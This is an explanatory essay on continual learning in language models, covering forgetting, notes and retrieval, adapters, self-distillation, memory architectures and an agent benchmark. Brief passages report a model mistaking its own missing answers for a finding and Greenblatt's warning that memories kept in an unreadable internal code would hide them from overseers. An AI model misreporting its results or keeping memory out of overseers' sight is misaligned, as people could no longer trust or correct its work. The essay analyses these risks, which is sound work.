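*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) supports him to some extent. The researchers compared models' answers to each question before and after common kinds of further training, in almost 30 combinations of model and training. Averages can hide forgetting, since a model that forgets one American president and learns another gets the same score. Even by this stricter count, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with the larger losses in knowledge and culture. Some apparent forgetting was only a change in how models wrote their answers. When asked who was president, a model specialised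 in programming might reply and then continue into computer code, which made its answer hard to find.

Standard tests can miss other losses. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on legal and medical material and then checked a wide range of abilities and habits. After legal training, a model with 80 billion weights did slightly better on standard tests of knowledge and of following instructions, but its scores on tasks in other languages fell by 16.4 per cent.

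Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues find that they forget slightly less, while Thede and colleagues find no consistent effect of size. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds that larger models forget more during fine-tuning, though it notes that they seem to forget less when the new dataset is large.

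*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a network's spare capacity matters more than its size alone. A network can store only a few bits of information per weight. Developers often train small models on enormous amounts of text because small models are cheap to run, and this can use up their capacity. In one experiment, a small model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could learn more Spanish only by losing some English. A large model may therefore have more room to learn, depending on how much text it has already been trained on.

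A model therefore doesn't always have to trade stability against plasticity. In the same study, having the model rehearse text it had generated itself nearly eliminated forgetting when it had spare capacity. Thede and colleagues take the opposite view, because keeping their models close to the originals reduced forgetting only by making them learn the new skill less well. But they used the same training settings throughout, and the choice of settings matters a great deal.

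### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked examples, usually someone else's, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of training settings for each. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left older abilities almost untouched. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new skill, but it made the older abilities worse.

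"RL's Razor" argues that the more training changes a model's behavior, the more the model forgets. There are usually many good ways to do a task, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on one near what the model already does. Suppose a manager wants a short memo about a disputed invoice. With reinforcement learning, any correct memo in the model's own style earns a good score. With supervised fine-tuning, the model has to copy the manager's memo, including turns of phrase that don't matter, so its behavior changes more.

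To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far the model's answers on the new task had drifted from the original model's. Drift accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71 per cent in the language models. In the toy task they could also work out which set of correct labels was closest to the model's existing answers. A model trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so the training examples seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

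Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *Retaining by Doing*, based on experiments with models of up to eight billion weights. They also found that the model's answers need not be completely fresh, because supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new examples at the start of each pass through the data.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenged this explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, just as it was becoming accepted. They repeated several of the earlier experiments with gentler settings for supervised fine-tuning, mainly a lower learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller. In one experiment, the model trained with gentler settings scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its older abilities. In another, it matched reinforcement learning on the new task and forgot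 essentially nothing. Researchers usually choose the settings that give the best score on the new task, which can be a bad choice for a model that has to keep its old skills.

The dispute isn't over, since Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and still found a gap. But both sides show that a language model can learn a new skill and keep nearly all its old ones. That weakens the idea that forgetting makes on-the-job learning impossible, at least for one or two rounds of training.

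A job would need many more rounds of updates. If a model were updated weekly and each update erased half a per cent of its remaining older abilities, it would have about 77 per cent of them left after a year (0.995^52 ≈ 0.77). A single experiment could easily miss a loss that small because of noise. The engineers would also have to know which abilities to check each week, and they could easily leave one out, as the example of the law firm's foreign client shows.

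### What remains if forgetting is solved

Lampinen thinks researchers spent too long on forgetting and that cumulative learning is the harder problem. For example, someone who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, yet they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as that much practice might suggest. There is also no general method for making what they learn in the context window last.

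He adds that a model may not need this ability for every purpose. For example, a model may find something new in an area of mathematics even if a mathematician would learn that area more efficiently.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sees several more unsolved problems. He told Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* that a system with human-level learning would have to collect training data from its own experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn new information without overwriting the old. Existing methods still rely on people to prepare the model's training data.

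Office work doesn't come sorted into what a model should learn and what it should ignore. Suppose that in one day the invoice model handles 40 bills, a manager corrects it about a supplier, and the same manager tells it to pay another bill late "just this once". The correction is a rule and the late payment is an exception, but both come as messages from the same person. A system that trained on everything might start paying bills late, but one that trained only on explicit corrections would miss most of what a new colleague learns by watching.

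Working out which action led to a result, which researchers call credit assignment, is also difficult. In the reinforcement learning experiments above, a model answers the same question several times, each answer is scored at once, and training favours the answers that score above average. An account manager who loses a renewal in March may have made the mistake in a phone call in November, and she can't go back and try a different approach with the same client. If she handles 12 renewals a year and makes 200 decisions on each, she has only 12 outcomes to help her judge 2,400 decisions. She manages partly by thinking about causes or asking the client what went wrong. A training method that gives every step in an attempt the same credit needs far more attempts to find the step that mattered.

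Liu describes a related problem. If several parts of an AI system learn at the same time and something goes wrong, it is hard to tell which part made the mistake.

Most office work also gets no score, so a model that learns from it has to judge its own performance. Greenblatt considers this one of the two main weaknesses of current AI systems as learners. The judgement also has to be reliable enough that training on it doesn't amplify its errors. If a model grades its own reports and slightly overrates long ones, training on those grades will produce longer and longer reports.

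A model that trains on work it has approved will learn from some of its own errors, even if it is a fairly good judge. Suppose 70 per cent of its work is right, and it approves 95 per cent of the good work and 30 per cent of the bad. About 12 per cent of what it approves will then be wrong. These will tend to be the mistakes it can't recognise, and training on them will make them more common. In a pilot experiment at Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own missing answers for a finding. A model might approve work like this and then learn to repeat it.

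### Is the gap with people one of degree?

The other weakness Greenblatt identifies is low sample efficiency. He guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then changing a lot in response to that one event. He sees no reason why reinforcement learning couldn't work the same way, so he considers both weaknesses matters of degree.

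He also expects developers to get around low sample efficiency before they fix it. For example, they can use more computing power where feedback is scarce or pool the experience of many copies of a model. He thinks AI will probably automate all of AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people do.

The essay *Continual Learning* takes nearly the opposite view, that progress on long-term memory and continual learning is effectively zero, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate and any confident date for AGI is an illusion. It reaches this conclusion partly because it doesn't count notes and retrieved documents as learning. If any lasting improvement counts, progress can be measured. Sample efficiency in particular is clearly a matter of degree, because one can count how many corrections a model needs.

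Greenblatt therefore seems right about the two weaknesses he names, but it is less clear that his argument covers Liu's list. There is no agreed measure of how well a system chooses which events in a working day to learn from, so it is hard to say whether models are getting better at it. Even a difference of degree can determine who gets the job when a manager has time to give only one correction.

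### Testing a model that keeps changing

A developer that solved these problems would still have reason to keep a model's weights fixed. It tests the model for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results apply to the version it tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that machine learning students learn to keep training and testing strictly separate, and that if a model keeps training after release, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

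Updates could weaken a model's safety training even if they involved nothing dangerous. Fine-tuning often has this effect, so Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among the abilities that a model might forget. A model that spent a month learning about invoices could become more willing to answer harmful requests, and nobody would find out by checking its invoices.

Developers could also have far more models to test. A developer that updated a separate model every week for each of 1,000 business customers would produce 52,000 versions a year. Customers might also dislike models that keep changing. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, says that people trust today's models partly because the weights are fixed, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might treat two users differently, which he sees as a problem for both security and consistency.

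Users could also teach a model bad habits. Transformer suggests that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. A busy office team might teach it to skip a check just by repeatedly telling it to. New employees pick up bad habits from their colleagues too, but if a developer pooled lessons from all its customers, as Greenblatt expects, a habit the model learned in one office could quickly spread to all the others.

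The developer can test every update before release, but this delays when users benefit from what the model has learned. If testing takes two weeks, a manager who corrects the model may have to correct the same mistake every day until the update is released.

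## How do today's systems make up for not learning, and what might replace that?

A manager can stop a model from repeating a mistake, without waiting for an update, by putting the correction somewhere the model will read it, such as the conversation or a file that the harness loads. Today's products mostly rely on some version of this, which leaves the weights as the developer tested them. Researchers are also trying to get such lessons into the weights, with methods that range from a small detachable add-on to networks that update some of their own weights as they read.

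A single correction can illustrate all of these. Suppose the accounts manager tells the model to split the amounts when the supplier bills two projects on one invoice, and explains that a charity pays for one of the projects and audits every bill. The model needs the rule and the reason when the supplier's next invoice arrives, but not when someone asks about holiday pay.

### Long contexts and compaction

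The simplest method is to keep the conversation open. The correction then stays in the context window word for word, and the model can apply it immediately to the next invoice. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that store a set of numbers for every token they have processed and use all of those numbers to generate the next token. Stating a rule once is therefore often enough, whereas training usually requires many examples.

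In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the case that longer context windows could make weight updates unnecessary. People often say that new employees aren't worth their pay for their first six months. If the context window could hold those six months of experience, the model might not need to learn in any other way.

He rejects this, partly because of the storage it would take. In Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, each token in the window takes up 320 kilobytes. The trained weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. This compares storage space, not knowledge, since a token takes fewer than 20 bits to write down. But it helps explain why a model can quote an invoice number from its window but not one it saw once in training, and why very long windows are expensive.

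Patel also thinks that people get good at a job by compressing what they see into intuitions, and that the compression itself helps them generalise. He mentions rare people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors, though unusual human brains are weak evidence about Transformers. He also quotes a more relevant remark from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when a company serves it with long ones. A model could therefore have all six months in its context window and still make poor use of the second month.

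The context window eventually fills up. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarises the session and continues in a new window with the summary in place of the full text. A summary that cuts 200,000 tokens to 2,000 might keep the instruction "split this supplier's invoices by project" but omit the detail about the charity. If the supplier then asks for a single payment to save trouble, the summary gives the model no reason to refuse.

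In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimisation he had worked hard to find with its help, because the summary hadn't recorded the reason for it.

### Notes, skill files and retrieval

Compaction lets a single session continue for longer, and notes carry lessons into later sessions. Commonly, the harness loads a short file of notes at the start of every session, and the notes point to longer documents that the model opens when it needs them. Some of these documents are skill files, which give instructions for one kind of task and sometimes a few worked examples. The manager's correction might become a line in the short file, "for this supplier, see the page on split invoices", and the page would give the rule, the reason for it and an example of a correctly split invoice.

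A context window has a good deal of room for notes. If a model has a window of a million tokens, keeps half of it free for the day's work and adds 2,000 tokens of permanent notes each working day, the notes will take 250 working days to fill the other half. Most notes could be much shorter, because they only have to record where to look. When the company moves to a newer model, that model can read the old notes and tidy them up. The manager can also read them and delete anything wrong.

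Knowing what to write is difficult because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and how that copy will understand a short sentence without the conversation around it. "Split the invoices" is clear on the day of the correction, but a month later a fresh copy could take it to mean every supplier's invoices. Models have also tended to bring up notes where they aren't relevant.

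Developers could train models to write and use notes better. After a task, the model would write notes, and a fresh copy would use them on a related task. Training would reward the model for how well the copy did and penalize long notes. Including a few unrelated tasks would teach models to ignore notes that don't apply.

When a company has more documents than a model can read, it can use retrieval, in which software searches the collection and puts the best-matching passages into the model's context window. According to Transformer, researchers at Meta introduced the method for language models in 2020, and ChatGPT and Gemini use it whenever they search the web. The manager's exact words remain available as long as the file is kept, but the model sees only what the search returns. If the supplier starts trading under a new name, a search for that name may miss the correction, and the model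 will have no sign that anything is missing. The model also has to recognize when to search, and an ordinary-looking invoice gives no sign that it should.

### Can notes carry a skill?

Patel's main objection is that some skills can't be passed on in words. In the June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having touched the instrument before. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play. Patel says this is the only way users can teach a language model anything. He repeats the comparison in the later essay and says he doesn't believe a model can build up new skills by passing notes to itself.

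His two examples show rather different problems. A better summary would have prevented the undone optimisation, because the missing information would have fit easily into a sentence. The saxophone lesson fails even with perfect notes, because the student has never trained her lips and fingers.

A model that starts work in an accounts office has already had an enormous amount of practice at reading invoices, so it is closer to a professional saxophonist joining a new band than to that student. The last player's pencil marks on the score would help her a great deal. Patel's objection is much stronger for work that training did not cover, such as telling a macrophage from its lookalikes on one laboratory's slides, where the difference may be hard to describe in words.

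Notes can also contain examples rather than instructions. Patel's rewrites of an essay improved a model's suggestions for the rest of the session. A harness could have saved the original paragraphs with his rewrites and loaded them next time. The model would then keep the examples that had helped, though it would not have everything an editor picks up over a year.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continual learning is mostly a distraction for AI researchers. Transformer quotes him as saying that companies only have to keep scaling up their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". This is a reasonable view for an employer, because if the model handles the supplier correctly in its sixth month, the manager has no reason to care whether it remembered the rule or looked it up. People have to move what they learn into long-term memory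 because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, but a model has less need to do this because it can reread a book-length file in seconds.

But Lambert is making a prediction about future systems, while Patel was describing the ones he had used. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer also quotes, makes the weaker claim that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. That could be true even if Patel is right about notes.

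In a comment on Patel's June essay, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning. He suggested that models might store their memories in an internal numerical code instead of words. This would partly answer the objection that text leaves out tacit knowledge. But the manager could no longer read or correct the notes, and Greenblatt warned that storing memories this way would greatly increase the risk of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

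### Adapters and replay

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) disturbs the model least of the methods that train new weights, because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small added set, called an adapter. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter can represent a change to that whole layer as the product of two tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the layer's total. Transformer compares an adapter's file size to that of a short phone video, and reports that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train adapters for Gemini.

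To turn the manager's correction into an adapter, somebody would have to collect or generate perhaps a few hundred invoices and split them properly. After training, the model would split the supplier's invoices without using space in its context window or searching for anything. It might not be able to give the reason unless the examples mentioned the charity. The company can remove the adapter to restore the original model. But an adapter fits only the model it was made for, so the company has to train a new one when it changes models, whereas it can copy its notes. According to Transformer, adapters are good for small updates but too limited for large changes of skill.

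Replay deals with forgetting by mixing old material into the new training data. IBM describes it as one of three broad strategies, alongside protecting important weights and adding capacity for new skills. The old material can be saved real data or examples the model generates itself. In the accounts office, the model would train on the split invoices together with ordinary ones from other suppliers, which would also teach it which invoices the rule doesn't cover. The extra material makes training longer. If it consists of real invoices, the company has to keep them, and after a procedure changes, the model will continue to train on the old one unless somebody removes the outdated invoices.

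### Moving a lesson from the window into the weights

An adapter still needs training examples, and a model can learn from a single example in its window. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, try to use the second ability to improve the training. They make the same model play two parts. The teacher sees a task and an expert's answer to it, while the student sees only the task. The student writes its own attempt, and training adjusts its weights so that, token by token, it comes closer to what the teacher would have written at the same point. The quantity to minimise is:

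L(w) = E[log P_w(y | x) − log P(y | x, c)]

Here x is the task, c is the expert's answer and y is an attempt by the student. P_w(y | x) is the probability that the student, with weights w, assigns to y, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that the teacher assigns to it. E is the average over many attempts by the student.

Suppose the student gives a probability of 20 per cent to splitting an invoice and 80 per cent to posting it to one project. The teacher, which has been shown how the manager did it, gives them 90 and 10. The loss is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. If training moves the student to 80 and 20, the loss falls to about 0.04. The researchers got better results in their experiments with the two models' roles in the formula swapped, so that it averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.

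The method should cause less forgetting than copying the expert because the teacher answers in the model's own style. On a task of choosing the right software tool, the teacher's answers differed from the original model's about half as much as did those of a model trained directly on the expert's answers. *RL's Razor*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, linked forgetting to this same difference.

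In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, learned three skills one after another: answering chemistry questions, choosing software tools and answering clinical questions. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary supervised fine-tuning its score on a skill fell as soon as training moved on.

A second test gave the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which had happened after its original training. The articles came to about 200,000 tokens, and the researchers generated a set of questions and answers roughly five times as long to train the model on. They then asked it direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed international aid that year.

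| How the model got the facts | Every detail right (%) | Indirect questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, but the right article in the window | 91 | 100 |

The last row slightly overstates how well retrieval works, because the researchers always supplied the correct article and a real search sometimes won't find it. Even so, for facts that fit in a document, the best of these training methods came close to the results of letting the model read the document but didn't match them. The case for self-distillation is stronger where there is no document to read, as with a habit or a way of working.

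It also took about two and a half times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, and four times as long. The benefit depends on how well the model learns from its context window. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with three billion weights, but four points better in one with seven billion and seven points better in one with 14 billion. If that trend continues, the largest models should gain most, though this is only one task and the models are small by current standards. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the student sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text..." when it had no text, because it had learned from a teacher that did.

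Later work has questioned how much to trust the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution, which makes the model as plastic as possible, and proposes a target that need not fully match that answer. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) analyses self-distillation mathematically and finds that it differs little from supervised fine-tuning when a model learns a single task. If that holds in practice, the main reason to use self-distillation would be to help the model retain what it learns over a series of tasks.

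Learning from the accounts manager's correction would be harder than anything in these tests, where every training example came with an expert's answer. The researchers leave learning from flawed examples or users' conversations to future work. Patel describes how the idea might extend to such cases. The teacher would be the model at the end of a long session, with everything it had learned still in its context window, and the student would be a fresh copy. Nobody would have to score the work, and the student would get feedback on every token instead of one grade at the end.

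Patel notes that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake, so the teacher's guidance on the rest is of little use. He thinks the teacher could fix this by rewriting the attempt from the mistake onward. A harder problem is that the teacher has information only from the session. If the manager had also said in the session to pay one bill late "just this once", the student might learn to pay late as well.

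### Models whose weights change as they read

With all the methods so far, training happens between sessions. In test-time training, the model trains on the text in front of it. It predicts each token, sees what the token really was, and adjusts its weights before it reads on:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

W_t is the set of weights after token t, and ℓ_t is the error in predicting that token. The gradient ∇ℓ_t shows which way to change the weights to reduce the error, and η sets the size of the step.

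*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses this to replace most of the Transformer's storage. The model looks back over only about the last 8,000 tokens and retains anything earlier only in its weights. It updates the weights after every thousand tokens, but only in the last quarter of the network. Each part that is updated also has a second layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training. That training also prepares the model for these updates by optimizing its starting weights to work well after them.

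In models with three billion weights, the method's next-token predictions improved with longer texts as much as a full Transformer's did, and it ran 2.7 times faster on 128,000 tokens. The researchers compare it to a student who can't recall the first word of a lecture but still benefits from the lecture years later. That kind of memory would suit a model that has to become familiar with a client's correspondence. But in an accounts office, a vague memory that some supplier's invoices need splitting could do more harm than no memory.

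*Titans* (2025), an architecture from Google, adds a separate memory network to the model. Only the memory changes during use, and it changes most when something surprises it:

M_t = (1 − α_t)M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t is the memory after token t. The gradient in the second line measures how surprising the new token x_t is, given what the memory already contains, and θ_t sets how much weight that surprise gets. S_t carries over some of the surprise from earlier tokens, in a proportion set by η_t, and α_t sets how much of the old memory to erase. Another routine invoice would barely change the memory, but the manager's correction would change it more. Because some of the surprise carries over, the memory would also tend to store the reason she then gave for the rule.

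*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results difficult for other researchers to reproduce.

Such memories may also be short-lived. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops a related memory, says that normally no learning or skill carries over to a new context once the memory has been cleared, and so describes the process as memorisation instead of training. An office that started each day with a cleared memory would have to correct the model again every morning, even though the model's weights had changed the day before. Corrections saved in a text file would still be available.

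Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, agree that test-time training does not last beyond the context, and try to fill the gap between memories that change constantly and weights that never do. Their model, Hope, combines a memory like that of Titans with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. A block with weights θ and an interval of C tokens follows this rule:

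θ_{i+1} = θ_i − Σ η_t g_t, if i is a multiple of C; otherwise θ_{i+1} = θ_i

The sum runs over the last C tokens, g_t is the error signal from token t, and η_t sets the size of the step. An ordinary Transformer is the special case with a single block that never updates after training. In Hope, a fast block might learn the manager's correction within minutes and lose it during a week of payroll work. A slower block could still have it, and the design lets the fast block recover it. How long anything lasts depends on the version. In one version, blocks reset to a learned starting point whenever their context ends.

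The researchers trained versions of Hope with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights from scratch. On tests of reading and common sense, the smaller one averaged 52.3 per cent, against 50.1 for a Transformer of the same size and 51.7 for Titans. The larger one averaged 58.0, against 53.4 for the Transformer and 56.8 for Titans. These tests don't measure whether a model keeps learning, so the scores show only that Hope is a good small language model.

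To test continual learning, the researchers converted larger models, Meta's Llama 3 with three and eight billion weights, to the new design. In one test, the models learned to sort customers' requests into categories introduced in stages. The converted models did better than unconverted ones that relied on their context windows, and better than models trained with elastic weight consolidation. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English from material in the context. The unconverted model could learn each language separately, but lost most of what it had learned when it had to learn one after the other. When the converted model, with three extra levels of memory, learned them in sequence, it did almost as well as the unconverted model had done on each language alone.

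Hope is much worse than the Transformer at exact recall. When the models had to find one particular entry among many similar ones in a text of about 16,000 tokens, the Transformer succeeded 61.4 per cent of the time and Hope 14.8 per cent. A variant of Hope that kept the Transformer's attention scored 60.8 per cent, so a model can have both kinds of memory, but it then needs the resources to run both.

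Reactions outside Google have been cautious. Bing Liu, who wrote the textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the model probably just forgets a little less. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought a model of Hope's size was far from useful for more than toy tasks. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, how far his results went towards solving continual learning, Behrouz said they might be enough, but he doubted it.

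### What companies have released

Transformer reported in January 2026 that the weights of the most capable models still did not change after release. Claude appears to remember its users because the software around the model saves information from their conversations in a separate database, which the model can read like any other file.

At least one widely used product does learn from its users. The programming tool Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests the next edit. According to Patel, Tab keeps training on more than 400 million requests a day, and it learns the same thing from all of them, which is what kinds of edit people accept. An accounts office that made ten corrections a day would need over 100,000 years to produce as many examples as Tab gets in a day. Tab may need far fewer, but Patel says no company has yet released a model that learns different things for different users,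 because one user doesn't provide enough data. Neither he nor Transformer describes a frontier model that updates its weights from each customer's use.

Some people in the industry expected faster progress. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In his June 2025 essay, Patel expected it to arrive more gradually. He thought companies would release an early, broken version first, because they have every incentive to ship new techniques quickly, and that this would give everyone plenty of warning.

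New companies are also working on the problem. Engram claims on its website that its models are "always training", and its founders discuss this claim in *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Dohare and colleagues tested that method as a remedy for loss of plasticity, not for forgetting, so the claim goes well beyond their experiments.

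Patel also suggests a much more speculative way round the shortage of data, which he calls dreaming. A model would use a lot of computing to build a simulation of its workplace and practise in it. His example is EfficientZero, which would probably beat a beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours to play, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. An accounts office would be harder to simulate than an Atari game, which has fixed rules that a program can learn, because the model would have to guess how suppliers and auditors behave. If it guessed wrong, it would learn to deal with the simulated people rather than the real ones.

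Patel imagines a model at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer would distil what the model had learned that week into the weights, perhaps by self-distillation. *AI 2027* describes a cruder version, in which developers fine-tune their model on new data from real jobs every week and eventually every day. In Patel's version, the user's verdict covers the whole week. If the model split 30 invoices correctly and got one wrong without anyone noticing, it would still get a thumbs up, and the mistake would go into the weights with everything else.

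## How much do current AI agents improve with experience?

Most benchmark scores can't show whether an agent learns from experience, because a better model scores higher even if it learns nothing from the tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro did well on GDPval, but it started each task with no memory of the earlier ones. A score that rises over a series of tasks doesn't prove learning either, since the later tasks may be easier. To measure learning, researchers have to compare the same agent with and without memory of its earlier tasks.

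Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, make this comparison on series of related problems. The agent works through a series in order and keeps its conversation, notes or files. It also attempts every problem with a fresh start. The researchers then calculate the gain:

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here r_with is the agent's average score with its accumulated experience, r_without is its average score without that experience, and r_max is the highest possible average score. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the experience produced.

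Suppose two agents answer questions about an unfamiliar database. Each can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries it used. Agent A needs 9 queries without experience and 6 with it, so its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2/0.6, or 33 per cent. Agent B needs 3 queries either way and scores 0.8, so its gain is zero. B is the better analyst and most employers would choose it, even though only A has learned anything about the database.

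### Six series with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench contains 301 problems in six series. Each series has a hidden structure that a model can't have learned in training but can infer from earlier problems. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience ought to help.

| Series | Problems | What an agent can discover | What earns a high score |
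|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Names and units in a database of product reviews | Correct answers with few queries |
| Software repairs | 19 | Layout and test commands of two code projects | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels transmitters use, even when silent | An accurate map of the occupied band |
| Patient survival | 20 | What drives a fictional disease, across five studies | Better estimates than the study's average |
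| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent | Profit per hand |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and price effects in three shops | Accurate five-year forecasts |

The database series is probably closest to ordinary office work. A column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these details can answer some later questions with a single query. After question 20, the researchers reorganise the database. For example, they add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier will use the wrong prices. An accounts clerk has much the same problem when the company changes software.

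### Does plain context beat a memory system?

The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and memory. Five kept the whole history in the context window. Others used a notepad that the model updated as it worked, or one of two memory systems, Mem0 and ACE. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. The last two combinations were Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both of which compact long sessions.

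| Memory | Model | Gain (%) | Cost of a full run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Whole history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
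| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

Every system improved on average, but even the best captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. That figure slightly understates how well the systems learned, because even a perfect learner couldn't reach 100 per cent. In the radio series, for example, some channels are almost silent for the first 30 scans, so no agent could know about them, yet the maximum score is based on having a complete map from the start.

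Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning does better than dedicated memory systems. This holds for the notepad and ACE with GPT-5.4, and for the notepad with Sonnet 4.6, but not for Mem0, which had almost exactly the same gain as plain context at the same cost. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where some figures differ from the paper's, Mem0 is ahead of plain context, at 22.4 per cent to 18.9, but the uncertainty is large enough that either could be better.

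The series are also short, which favours plain context. A memory system discards detail to save space, which helps little when most of the history fits in the context window. If an agent had handled a company's invoices for a year, much of its history would not fit. The result is a good reason not to pay for ACE on a job of a few dozen tasks, but it is little evidence of which method would work best after a year.

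More capable models also don't always learn more from experience. Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap model, gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Sonnet 4.6 gained more than the more expensive Opus 4.7, though the second difference is less certain. Gains also varied widely between kinds of work. Claude Code captured 65 per cent of the available improvement in forecasting furniture sales and 44 per cent on the database. Sonnet 4.6, given its whole history, clearly learned about sales and radio channels, but hardly at all about patients, software or poker.

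In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only these 12 systems. None of them uses a Claude Fable model or GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the strongest models of 2026 learn better.

### How experience can make an agent worse

Asawa and colleagues give an example of this failure from the furniture series, in which an agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. After the next round it decided that it had underestimated them, and forecast 321 rising to 580, or growth of roughly 16 per cent a year. Growth rates in this series are constant and the agent had several years of earlier experience to work from, but it overfitted to the latest observation.

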